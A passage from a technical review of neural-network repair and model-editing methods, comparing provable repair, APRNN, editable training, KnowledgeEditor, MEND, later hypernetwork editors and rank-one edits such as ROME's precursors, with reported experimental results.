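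In the revised 2023 version, Sohn and colleagues report that Arachne's patches also corrected 61.3% of unseen misbehaviour on average, compared with 10.2% for a competing repair technique that took tens of times longer. They also used Arachne to reduce bias in a gender classifier and to repair a model that judges the sentiment of text. But this kind of search can't show that a patch is the smallest possible, and when it fails to find a patch, one may still exist.

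### Repair as a verification problem

In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) looked for the exact smallest change to a network's weights that would make it classify a given set of misclassified inputs with their correct labels. They measured the change either by the sum of the absolute changes to the weights (the ℓ₁ norm) or by the largest absolute change to any one weight (the ℓ∞ norm).

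Goldberger and colleagues based their method on verifiers, programs that take a fixed network and determine whether any input leads to a forbidden output. They exchanged the roles of input and weights. If a repair changes only one layer, the layers before it compute the same values as before, so the changes to that layer's weights can serve as the input of a new network made up of the edited layer and those after it. The verifier then determines whether any change of size δ or less produces the correct labels. A binary search over δ narrows down the smallest change that works.

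This is slow because verification is NP-complete, so every known algorithm for it can take exponential time in the worst case. Each additional input to correct also adds another copy of the network to the verification problem. Repairing the output layer is much easier because no non-linear function follows it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the repair becomes a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Solvers can handle very large linear programs.

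Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and an intruder, and returns one of five turning advisories. In certain situations it broke a safety rule that permits only a weak turn or no turn. They corrected one known violation, used a verifier to search for another, added that to the list, and repeated the process. After several days they stopped the program while it was checking the third modification.

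Goldberger and colleagues also tested whether a minimal change does minimal harm. They trained a digit classifier to give odd labels to 100 secret images, called watermarks, which let an owner recognise a stolen copy. They then computed the smallest change to the output layer that would alter the label of a single watermark. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to an average of 87% after the smallest ℓ∞ change and 94% after the smallest ℓ₁ change, though for one watermark the ℓ₁ change reduced it to 56%. In the case they plotted, the ℓ∞ solution altered almost all of the layer's 1,500 weights slightly, while the ℓ₁ solution altered one weight a lot. So a provably smallest change can still do considerable damage, and the amount depends on how we measure the size of the change.

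*Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the approach to changes in several layers. Sotoudeh and Thakur changed only one layer and removed the source of the exponential running time.

### The two roles of a weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the difficulty with a tiny network. For positive inputs x, its output can be written as

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

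The second neuron outputs zero until x reaches 1, so the graph of N has two straight pieces. The output is −x between 0 and 1 and stays at −1 beyond 1. Every ReLU network is made of such pieces, called linear regions, though with many inputs the regions are many-sided volumes instead of intervals.

Changing the weight on x in the second neuron from 1 to 2 makes the neuron compute ReLU(2x − 1). The slope of the second piece changes from 0 to 1, and the piece starts at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1 because the neuron switches on earlier. A single weight therefore determines both where a region lies and what the network computes inside it.

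This makes the output a non-linear function of the weight. At x = 0.75, with weight w, the second neuron outputs ReLU(0.75w − 1). Raising w from 1 has no effect until w reaches 4/3, after which the output rises. In a larger network, changing one layer can switch many later neurons on or off. Each combination of on and off neurons gives a different set of equations, and the number of combinations can double with every neuron.

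Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two roles with what they call a decoupled network, which contains two copies of the original network. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines only which neurons are on for a given input. The other, the value channel, computes the output. Its neurons pass on their values if their counterparts in the activation channel are on, and give zero otherwise. Before repair, the two copies are identical, so the decoupled network gives the same outputs as the original.

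A repair changes weights only in the value channel. If we raise the second neuron's weight to 2 there, the neuron still switches on at x = 1, because the activation channel has not changed. Only the function beyond that point is different. For a fixed input, the pattern of on and off neurons is now constant, and what remains is multiplication and addition. If Δ lists the changes to the weights of one layer, the new output is

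N′(x) = N(x) + J(x)Δ

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. In an ordinary network this formula is an approximation that holds for small changes. In a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size, as long as they stay within one layer. It also works for smooth activation functions, because the value channel replaces the curve with its tangent at the point that the activation channel supplies.

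### A repair worked by hand

The tiny network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5, and −1 for the input 1.5. Suppose we want the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. Let a be the change to the first neuron's weight, b the change to the second neuron's weight and c the change to the second neuron's constant. Only the first neuron is on at 0.5, and both are on at 1.5, so

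N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5a

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The requirements become

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c ≤ 0

The first line requires a to lie between 0.6 and 1. A larger a lowers the second output further, and b and c would have to offset this, so the sum of absolute changes is smallest when a = 0.6. The second line then requires 1.5b + c to be at least 1.7. A unit of b contributes 1.5 and a unit of c only 1, so the smallest repair uses b alone, with a = 0.6, b = 1.133 and c = 0. The two outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, each just inside its permitted range.

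A classifier gives an image a certain label when that label's score exceeds every other score. Requiring a label gives a set of linear inequalities, so the same method applies. The program computes the Jacobian for each image, collects the inequalities and passes them to a standard solver, which minimises either the ℓ₁ or the ℓ∞ norm. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

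### What the proof covers

If the solver finds a solution, every specified input is guaranteed to get the desired output, and the change is the smallest one to the chosen layer that achieves this under the chosen norm. If the solver finds none, this proves that no change to that layer of the decoupled network would work. Fine-tuning can't provide such a proof, because after a failed run another learning rate might still work.

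The proof does not cover any other input. In the worked example, the output at x = 2 changes from −1 to about 0.07, although nobody asked for a change there. The repaired network's output also jumps at x = 1, from about −1.6 to about −0.47. An ordinary ReLU network can't jump like this, because its pieces always meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the change to the weights in the hope of preserving other behaviour, but the watermark experiment shows that the size of the weight change can be only loosely connected to how much other behaviour is preserved.

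### From single inputs to regions

A specification can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, we may want the right label for every image on the line between a clear photograph of a digit and a foggy version of it. Polytope repair, named after the many-sided shapes that such specifications describe, reduces this to a finite problem. Within one linear region the output is a linear function of the input, so if it satisfies the inequalities at the corners of a shape, it satisfies them everywhere inside. The program therefore cuts each specified shape along the boundaries of the linear regions and requires the right output at every corner of the resulting pieces. Suppose the tiny network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. We need to check only 0.5, 1.5 and both sides of the boundary at 1, and lowering the first neuron's weight by 0.2 meets the specification.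 This reasoning depends on the decoupled network, since in an ordinary network the repair could move the boundaries and create new corners. It also requires activation functions made of straight pieces. Finding the boundaries was practical only for lines and flat, two-dimensional slices of the input space.

### Three experiments

The first experiment used SqueezeNet and the difficult photographs, such as the squirrel that the network labels "sea lion". The table shows the drawdown in percentage points on about 500 ordinary images. Fine-tuning has two figures because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried two batch sizes (numbers of images per gradient step).

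| Photographs corrected | Provable repair, best layer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

Both methods classified all the given photographs correctly, and provable repair did less than half as much damage in every row. However, its figures are for the best layer, and finding that layer means repairing several and testing each one. With all 752 photographs, repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten in sequence took over four hours. Fine-tuning took between 80 minutes and two and a half hours. Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried fine-tuning a single layer and stopping early. This did no damage, but with 752 photographs it left accuracy on them at about 19%, almost where it had started.

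In the second experiment, the repair had to make a digit classifier label 100 digits correctly at every level of fog between clear and fully fogged. The test then used 10,000 other foggy digits, on which the classifier's accuracy was 19.5% before the repair.

| Method | Accuracy on other foggy digits | Drawdown on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, last layer | 65.5% | 5.9 points | 18 seconds |
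| Provable repair, second layer | 62.4% | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 57.2% | 31.4 points | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 79.5% | 3.2 points | 2 seconds |

With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning beat the last-layer repair on both accuracy and drawdown. It gained 17 more points on foggy digits than the second-layer repair, with 0.8 points more drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur call fine-tuning's advantage in such cases slight, which understates it. Their stronger argument is that fine-tuning is erratic. In a run with 50 digits, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate never produced a repair and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 85 points. Even the successful run provides no guarantee for fog levels that were not sampled in training. On this task, the reason to prefer provable repair is that guarantee, since fine-tuning with well-chosen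 settings scores better on average.

The third experiment returned to the aircraft network. Sotoudeh and Thakur took ten flat slices of its five-dimensional input space that contained violations of a safety rule. The rule permits either of two advisories, but a linear program can't express an either-or condition, so at each corner they required whichever of the two the network already ranked higher. Only the last layer could be repaired. The repair took 21 seconds and covered every point on all ten slices. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations elsewhere and broke none of 5,466 test points that had been right before. Fine-tuning ran for 78 minutes without finishing. It corrected slightly more of the other violations, 5,250, but broke 650 of the correct points and raised the number of errors on its own training points from 3 to 181.

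Sotoudeh and Thakur contrast their 21 seconds with the several days that Goldberger and colleagues spent on the same network, but the two tasks differed. Goldberger and colleagues were using a verifier to check the rule in all five dimensions when they stopped their run, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's ten slices leave most of that space unchecked.

### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network takes longer to run than the original, and tools built for ordinary networks may not accept it. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) keeps the ordinary network and changes only its weights and constants. Its tool, APRNN, adds inequalities that hold each neuron in a chosen state for the specified inputs. For example, if a neuron with weight w and constant b should stay on for the input −1.5, the linear program includes −1.5w +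 b ≥ 0. With every state fixed, the output is again linear in the unknowns. For single inputs, APRNN changes the weights of one layer and can also adjust the constants of later layers.

The extra inequalities can exclude repairs that would have worked, so a repair may exist even when the solver finds none. But the user can try again with different neuron states, which a decoupled network doesn't allow. Tao and colleagues give an example with a small network whose output should be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3 and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. All three inputs lie in one linear region, where the middle output must be the average of the outer two. That average is at most 0.45, so no repair that keeps the regions fixed can succeed. APRNN found a repair by moving a region boundary between the points. The earlier proof that no repair exists therefore applies only to decoupled networks,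 and an ordinary network may still be repairable.

Tao and colleagues compared the two methods on three digit classifiers, correcting 100 foggy digits in each. Both methods corrected all 100 every time. The table gives the drawdown on clear digits and the gain in accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits, in percentage points.

| Classifier | APRNN: drawdown | APRNN: gain | Decoupled: drawdown | Decoupled: gain |
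|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 neurons wide | 1.3 | 31.5 | 2.1 | 23.3 |
| 9 layers, 100 neurons wide | 2.7 | 19.1 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| 9 layers, 200 neurons wide | 1.4 | 24.7 | 3.9 | 6.6 |

The methods edited different layers in the first and third classifiers, which may account for some of the difference. The gap in drawdown was largest in the second classifier, where both methods edited the weights of the same layer. APRNN was slower on both of the deeper classifiers, taking 372 seconds on the widest classifier compared with 15 seconds for the other method.

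Tao and colleagues' method also worked on much larger networks. They used it to correct 50 difficult photographs in ResNet152, which has 60 million weights, and in VGG19, which has 144 million. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.3 points in ResNet152 and 0.7 points in VGG19, and each repair took about an hour or less. Their version of the decoupled method ran out of memory on both networks.

APRNN repaired the aircraft network so that it provably satisfies five safety rules for every valid input, which the earlier methods could not do. Tao and colleagues divided the whole valid input space into 27,600 small five-dimensional shapes and required the rules to hold in all of them. The repair took 102 seconds. This was feasible because the network has only five inputs. The number of corners of each shape can double with each added dimension, and a digit image has 784 pixels. When Tao and colleagues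 required correct labels under small changes to individual pixels, they could cover 16 pixels at once, and the repair took more than three and a half hours.

Smooth activation functions remain a weakness. When a digit classifier used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU found in most transformers, correcting 100 foggy digits reduced accuracy on clear ones by 42 points. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, nevertheless extended provable repair to transformer image classifiers, again without changing the architecture.

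## Learned editors, from image classifiers to language models

Unlike Arachne and provable repair, which compute each correction from scratch, a learned editor does most of the computation in advance. A training program makes thousands of practice corrections and adjusts either the network or a separate editing program until a quick edit fixes its target without changing other answers. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers and a translation model in 2020, and had applied it to a language model of 11 billion weights by October 2021. The papers cite one another, so this is the clearest route from classifier research to language models.

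### Training a network to accept edits

The editor in Editable Neural Networks is ordinary gradient descent, limited to a few steps. Sinitsin and colleagues express a correction as a number that should reach zero. For an image x and a wanted label y*,

l(θ) = maxᵧ log p(y|x, θ) − log p(y*|x, θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights. The value is zero when y* is the most probable label, and positive otherwise. The editor moves the weights against the gradient of l until it reaches zero, or gives up after ten steps.

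This works on any classifier but can do a lot of damage. Editable training therefore looks for starting weights from which the same few steps do less harm. At each training step, the program picks an image, gives it a random label as a practice correction, and runs the editor to get new weights θ̂. It then minimises

L_base(θ) + c_edit max(0, l(θ̂)) + c_loc E[ KL( p_θ ‖ p_θ̂ ) ]

The first term is the usual training loss. The edit loss is positive if the correction failed, and the locality loss measures how much the edit changed predictions on other images. The constants c_edit and c_loc set the balance between the three terms.

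The program minimises this with respect to θ, the weights before the edit. Every step from θ to θ̂ is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result of the edit. Training through a learning procedure is a form of meta-learning. On CIFAR-10, this method made training about 2.5 times slower.

Sinitsin and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test on classifiers trained this way. The table gives drawdown in percentage points and includes two of the ordinary-training results for comparison.

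| Training | Editor | Part edited | Test error before edits | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient descent | Whole network | 6.3% | 3.8 |
| Ordinary | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 6.3% | 1.77 |
| Editable | Gradient descent | Whole network | 6.34% | 1.42 |
| Editable | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 6.31% | 0.86 |
| Editable, higher c_loc | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 7.19% | 0.65 |

Switching to RMSProp and editing only the third chain of layers reduced drawdown from 3.8 to 1.77 without any special training, and editable training then roughly halved it to 0.86. Test error barely changed. A tenfold increase in c_loc reduced drawdown further, but the classifier then made more mistakes before any edits.

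Sinitsin and colleagues also applied the method to networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The benefit depended on which layer they edited. With a ResNet-18, editable training reduced the drawdown from editing an existing chain only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. When they added a new layer and edited that instead, drawdown was 0.57 points with the editing losses and 2.80 without them.

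They then corrected the network's answers on 1,000 photographs, one at a time, from the collection of difficult images that Sotoudeh and Thakur later used. Average drawdown was 4.54 points for the original network and 0.146 for the best editable one, which was trained with practice labels about as probable under the network as the correct labels for difficult photographs usually are. Sinitsin and colleagues also checked whether an edit carried over to the most similar image in the test set. It did in about 86% of cases, but they give no figure for an ordinary network, so we can't tell how much editable training contributed.

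In the paper's last experiment, Sinitsin and colleagues moved from images to text, training a transformer to translate German into English. They counted an edit as successful when the desired translation became more probable than every alternative they had generated. The editor changed only the final decoder layer. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. Both the ordinary and the editable model scored about 34.8 before editing. An edit lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.76 points on average and the editable model's by 0.35. With smaller gradient steps, the editable model's drop shrank to 0.17, but they did not report the ordinary model's result with those steps.

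### KnowledgeEditor

Editable training has a drawback for language models because it requires training the model again before editing it. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) avoided this in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* by training a second network to edit the original model. A network that produces weights for another network is called a hypernetwork.

"Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models" lists its own requirements for an editor, and their names are easy to confuse with the terms used here. In that paper, "generality" means that an editor works on models that were not prepared for editing. "Reliability" means making the correction and preserving everything else, which this report separates into reliability and locality. "Consistency" means that a correction also holds for paraphrases, which this report calls generality.

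The hypernetwork, KnowledgeEditor, takes in the question, the model's current answer and the wanted answer. For each weight matrix it computes a change from the fine-tuning gradient G:

ΔW = s (M ⊙ G + B)

⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. M scales each entry of the gradient, B adds an offset, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch off the change to that matrix. M and B are as large as the weight matrix, so KnowledgeEditor builds each from two vectors to limit its own size.

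During training, De Cao and colleagues minimised the loss on the new answer while limiting the KL divergence between the old and new models on other inputs. They tightened this limit by a fifth whenever more than 90% of practice edits succeeded. On a BERT model that judges whether claims are true, 98.8% of edits succeeded and the edited model kept 98.1% of its other predictions. It also gave the new verdict on 83% of paraphrases of the edited claim, or 95% when training had included paraphrases.

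### How MEND edits a model

KnowledgeEditor worked on models of up to about 140 million weights. Mitchell and colleagues wanted an editor for models nearly a hundred times larger, and MEND edits models of that size by using the structure of the gradient.

Let u be the vector entering a layer, W its weight matrix and a = Wu the result before the non-linear function. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects only aᵢ, and it does so at a rate of uⱼ. Therefore

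∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ

and the whole gradient is the outer product δuᵀ. If u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the rows of the gradient are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The two vectors contain everything in the matrix. For text, the gradient is a sum of such products, one per token.

The saving is enormous in a large model. With vectors of length 10,000, each token's contribution takes 20,000 numbers to describe instead of 100 million. Even a simple linear editor that took in the full matrix and returned a rank-one update would need about 2 trillion weights. MEND instead joins u and δ into one vector z and passes it through a small network:

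h = z + σ(U₁V₁z + b)

g(z) = h + σ(U₂V₂h)

(These formulas leave out some scales and offsets that differ between layers.) U₁, V₁, U₂ and V₂ are thin matrices, which keeps the network small. Splitting the output in half gives two new vectors, ũ and δ̃, and the edit is

W′ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

where the sum runs over tokens and α is a step size that MEND learns for each layer.

To see what one term of this edit does, apply the new matrix to some later input v:

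W′v = Wv − α δ̃ (ũ · v)

The dot product ũ · v is large when v points in a similar direction to ũ, and zero when they are perpendicular. So ũ determines which inputs the edit affects, and δ̃ determines how their outputs change. Fine-tuning uses u and δ unchanged, while MEND can learn to adjust ũ so that it matches paraphrases of a question but not unrelated questions.

Each round of training has four steps:

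1. The program draws a question with a new answer, a paraphrase of that question, and an unrelated question.
2. It computes the fine-tuning gradient for the first question, transforms it with MEND, and edits the model.
3. It runs the edited model on the other two questions and computes 0.1 × L_edit + L_loc. L_edit is −log p′(y|x) for the new answer to the paraphrase, and L_loc is the KL divergence on the unrelated question.
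4. It adjusts MEND's weights to lower this loss, and returns to the unedited model for the next round.

The two losses resemble those of Editable Neural Networks, except that L_edit uses a paraphrase, so training directly rewards generality. The language model's own weights never change between edits, so, unlike editable training, MEND needs no gradients of gradients and no second copy of the model for comparison.

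MEND initializes its small network to return its input unchanged, so training starts from something close to ordinary fine-tuning. It also rescales u and δ to a common range. On distilGPT-2, 86% of edits succeeded with both features, 27% without this initialization and 2% without the rescaling. On a BART question-answering model, removing either feature lowered the success rate by only a few points.

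### Results on large models

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on GPT-J and T5-XXL. Edit success is the average accuracy on the edited input and related ones. The "fine-tuning with KL" baseline adds the locality loss to fine-tuning.

| Method | GPT-J: edit success | GPT-J: rise in perplexity | T5-XXL: edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 0.125 | 87% |
| Fine-tuning with KL | 36% | 0.109 | 85% |
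| KnowledgeEditor | 1% | 0.068 | 4% |
| MEND | 88% | 0.031 | 89% |

On T5-XXL, where every method lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, MEND beat plain fine-tuning by only two points. The GPT-J result is more impressive, with a success rate eight points higher and a quarter of the damage. However, each GPT-J edit made the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens that distilGPT-2 had generated, rather than changing a fact. The related inputs were the same passage with part of the beginning cut off, which is a much easier test of generality than a reworded question.

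KnowledgeEditor's collapse is surprising because it had succeeded on 98% of edits to the much smaller BART. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that M and B, with only two vectors each, cannot carry enough information for longer answers. They also think translating text directly into weight changes is hard.

Mitchell and colleagues couldn't run editable training on the large models because it needed too much memory. On distilGPT-2, which was small enough, editable training beat MEND, with 93% of edits succeeding and a perplexity rise of 0.094, compared with 86% and 0.225. MEND's advantages were that it scaled to larger models and left the model unchanged until someone needed an edit. It was weak on locality because Mitchell and colleagues drew the unrelated questions at random, and such questions rarely resemble the edited one closely enough to train MEND to limit how far an edit's effects spread.

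### What the citations show

Mazzia and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues with introducing the concept of knowledge editing, and the later papers support giving Sinitsin's group a central place. Two papers from April 2021 build on the group's work, one on classifiers and one on language models.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested provable repair of image classifiers on the same collection of difficult photographs and took their fine-tuning baseline from Sinitsin and colleagues. They did not test editable training itself because, they argued, it reduces to fine-tuning when the original training data is unavailable. Their baseline applied plain gradient descent to every weight, so they did not compare provable repair with RMSProp on a single chain, the best editor that Sinitsin and colleagues had found for ordinary networks.

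On the language side, De Cao and colleagues also took a fine-tuning baseline from Sinitsin and colleagues, this time with RMSProp. In October, Mitchell and colleagues drew on both lines of work. They cite both papers when defining the editing problem, compare MEND with both methods, reuse De Cao and colleagues' data, and report damage as drawdown. They also cite provable repair, but only to set it aside.

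Sotoudeh and Thakur listed generalisation as a requirement six months before MEND. De Cao and colleagues published the same requirement in the same month as Sotoudeh and Thakur, under the name "consistency", and Mitchell and colleagues used De Cao and colleagues' paraphrases. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that the requirement passed from classifier repair to language models. Arachne is not on this route, since neither Sinitsin and colleagues nor Mitchell and colleagues cite it.

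Mitchell and colleagues also misdescribe provable repair. They say it finds the update with the smallest ℓ₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. But Sotoudeh and Thakur minimise the ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ norm, because a linear program can express either one. An ℓ₂ norm would require a different kind of solver.

### Whether small weight changes do little harm

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned transformers while limiting how much each weight could change. De Cao and colleagues objected that a network is highly non-linear, so a tiny change in its weights can change its output on many inputs. They argued that an editor should limit changes in the outputs instead. Mitchell and colleagues later used this argument to set aside a different method, provable repair.

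To test this, they trained one version of KnowledgeEditor with a limit on the L2 norm of the weight change and another with a limit on KL divergence. The table compares both with fine-tuning all layers. "Kept" is the share of other predictions that stayed the same.

| Method | Fact-checking: success | Fact-checking: kept | Questions: success | Questions: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no limit | 100% | 87.0% | 100% | 67.6% |
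| Fine-tuning, ℓ∞ limit | 100% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| KnowledgeEditor, L2 limit | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.1% | 46.7% |
| KnowledgeEditor, KL limit | 98.8% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 98.7% |

A hypernetwork changed more than half of the model's other predictions with the L2 limit, but less than 2% with the KL limit. For fine-tuning, though, a limit on the weights helped. It more than halved the share of changed predictions on fact-checking and cut it from 32% to 4% on question answering, although many edits there failed. Similarly, Sinitsin and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the original task reduced the drawdown of their best editor for an ordinary network from 1.77 to 1.24 points.

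In these experiments, fine-tuning with the ℓ∞ limit reduced test performance by only 0.1% on fact-checking and 0.35% on question answering. The hypernetwork caused the worst damage. Mitchell and colleagues therefore overstate these results when they cite them as evidence that weight limits cannot prevent significant damage when fine-tuning on a single example.

The objection still applies to provable repair in principle, as Goldberger and colleagues' watermark experiment shows. But provable repair can also constrain outputs directly, because its specification can include inputs that the network already gets right, and Sotoudeh and Thakur included some. In the experiment with the difficult photographs, it also did less damage than fine-tuning. Scale was a better reason to leave it out, because the largest network Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired had under a million weights, while MEND's targets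 had billions.

### Learned editors since 2025

Learned editors remain an active line of work. *EMSEdit* (2025) presents one of several successors to MEND and describes how their training differs. MALMEN, for example, saves memory by computing gradients for the language model and for the editor separately. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still treats hypernetwork editing as a separate family of methods.

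MEND's practice edits all start from the original model, but after many real edits the model is no longer the one it trained on. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such editors tend to fail after about 100 edits in a row. The paper's method, RLEdit, trains the editor on sequences of edits, each applied to the model that the previous ones left behind. Its loss also includes a term for whether recent edits still hold and a penalty on the L2 norm of each update. Learned editing thus returned to limiting weight changes, this time alongside a KL term instead of in place of one. The paper reports that the editor still worked after more than 20,000 edits.

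Another line of work changes the editor's training objective. MEND's training rewards only correct answers to paraphrases. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) rewards correct answers to questions that combine the new fact with something else the model knows. After an edit about who became UK prime minister, for example, the model should be able to give the prime minister's year of birth. The paper tested this on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using questions whose answers did not appear in the text of the edit. The unedited model answered 9.2% correctly, compared with 8.2% after editing with MEND, 12.7% with MEMIT and 22.4% with PropMEND. Training MEND on the same collection of facts did not help, so the gain probably came mainly from the new objective.

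PropMEND only matched the score the model reached when Liu and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt. Its performance also depended on the kinds of question it had been trained on. On a second dataset, its accuracy was 64.0% for familiar relations and entities, but 17.7% when both were new. Liu and colleagues got better results by editing layers below the top three, which MEND edits by default. KnowledgeEditor, by contrast, had mostly learned to change attention weights. Learned editors can evidently work in different parts of a model, much as Hase and colleagues found for ROME.

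By 2026, researchers were using hypernetworks to add whole documents to a model. Systems such as Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE turn a document into a LoRA, a weight change of the form BA, where B and A are thin matrices. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes how Doc-to-LoRA does this in a single pass, without a gradient search. In the version that *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) studies, the hypernetwork summarises the text as a vector h and computes

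A = tanh(W_A h), B = tanh(W_B h)

with the outputs reshaped into matrices of rank 4. These systems translate text directly into weights, the step that Mitchell and colleagues had thought was holding KnowledgeEditor back. A likely reason they succeed is that they use a large language model to process the text first, whereas KnowledgeEditor used a small recurrent network.

The newer systems also have trouble accumulating changes. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that storing a separate LoRA for every document becomes unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They found that the updates a hypernetwork generates for different documents point in much more similar directions than fine-tuned updates. They therefore merge the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents and generate one LoRA from the result, which worked better than merging the finished weight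 changes. *vSFT* (2026) is closer to the original purpose of correction. A supervisor gives an agent feedback in words, and a hypernetwork turns it into changes to the agent's weights while the agent is in use.

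## Rank-one updates, from image models to ROME and MEMIT

MEND learns from thousands of practice edits how to turn a gradient into a weight change. ROME needs no practice edits, because a formula gives the weight change directly from the vector that enters the layer and the vector that should come out. The formula comes from a theory of memory that is much older than network repair or model editing. Researchers applied the formula to an image generator and an image classifier before language models.

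### A matrix as a memory

In 1972, Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each published a description of a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. One vector in each pair, the key, retrieves the other, the value. If all the keys k₁, k₂, … have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the matrix

W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

stores every pair perfectly. Multiplying W by k₁ gives v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + …, where the first dot product is 1 and the rest are 0, so the result is v₁. Adding another pair does not disturb the old ones, as long as the new key is perpendicular to all of them.

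A matrix with N columns has room for only N perpendicular keys, and a trained layer receives far more inputs than that, many of them similar. Kohonen, writing with Ruohonen in 1973, therefore gave up exact recall and chose the W with the smallest total squared error, Σ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖². With the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V, this W satisfies

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The matrix KKᵀ, usually written C, measures how strongly the stored keys point along each direction. We can treat any linear layer of a network as such a linear associative memory, with its input as the key and its output as the value, without changing what the layer computes.

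### Changing a rule in an image generator

A GAN turns random numbers into images, and its weights encode rules, such as what the top of a church tower looks like. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) aimed to change such a rule for every image the generator could produce. In their interface, a user copies a hat from one generated image, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks the heads of a few more horses. The program then alters one layer of the generator, and new images show horses wearing hats. Each change takes about eight seconds.

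In one typical layer, the key is a list of 512 features at a single location in the image. The value is a 3 × 3 patch with 256 features at each point, or 2,304 numbers in all. Similar parts of different images produce similar keys, so giving one key a new value changes a whole class of objects.

Bau and colleagues looked for the matrix that minimises the error on the old pairs while giving exactly the wanted value v\* for the chosen key k\*. The solution has the form

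W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

where Λ is a vector. The change is an outer product of two vectors, which makes it a rank-one update. Its direction, C⁻¹k\*, depends on the key and on C but not on the value that the user wants to store. The layers of a GAN also contain non-linear steps, so no formula gives Λ exactly. Bau and colleagues fixed the direction and found Λ by gradient descent.

They tested the method by turning domes into spires in 10,000 generated images of churches. They measured changes outside the domes with LPIPS, a score for how different two images look.

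| What the optimiser could change | Dome pixels turned into spire | Change elsewhere (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, in the direction C⁻¹k\* | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| One layer, in any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 |
| All weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |

Confining the change to one layer removed only a little of the damage, and holding its direction fixed removed most of the rest. How Λ was found also mattered. A version that kept the direction but optimised Λ directly scored 80.0% and 0.10. When the task was to make faces smile, fine-tuning all the weights raised the share of smiling faces from 78.4% to 85.8%, slightly more than the rank-one method's 84.4%, but fine-tuning changed the rest of the face ten times as much.

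Another test removed the watermarks that the generator had learned from stock photographs. Of 1,000 images, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. A rank-one change removed them all. Switching off the 30 neurons most closely associated with the watermark text left six at the bottom, and switching off 60 left four and began to distort the pictures. In this test, a direction that combined many neurons was a more precise target than a list of individual neurons. Bau and colleagues suggested that people would also want to rewrite the rules of other models, such as GPT-3.

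### Editing a classifier with one example

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted the method to image classifiers. They wanted VGG16 to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which are rare in its training data. They took a photograph of a police van, marked the road and covered it with a snow texture. They used the snowy version's features just before the chosen layer as the keys, and the original version's features just after the layer as the values. The edit therefore makes the layer respond to a snowy road as it would to an ordinary one, without using the label "police van".

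For the test, they collected photographs of seven other classes on snow, including fire trucks, school buses and racing cars. They found about 20 for each class, but only nine for traffic lights. The edit reduced errors on several of these classes. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help, whether it changed one layer or that layer and all later ones.

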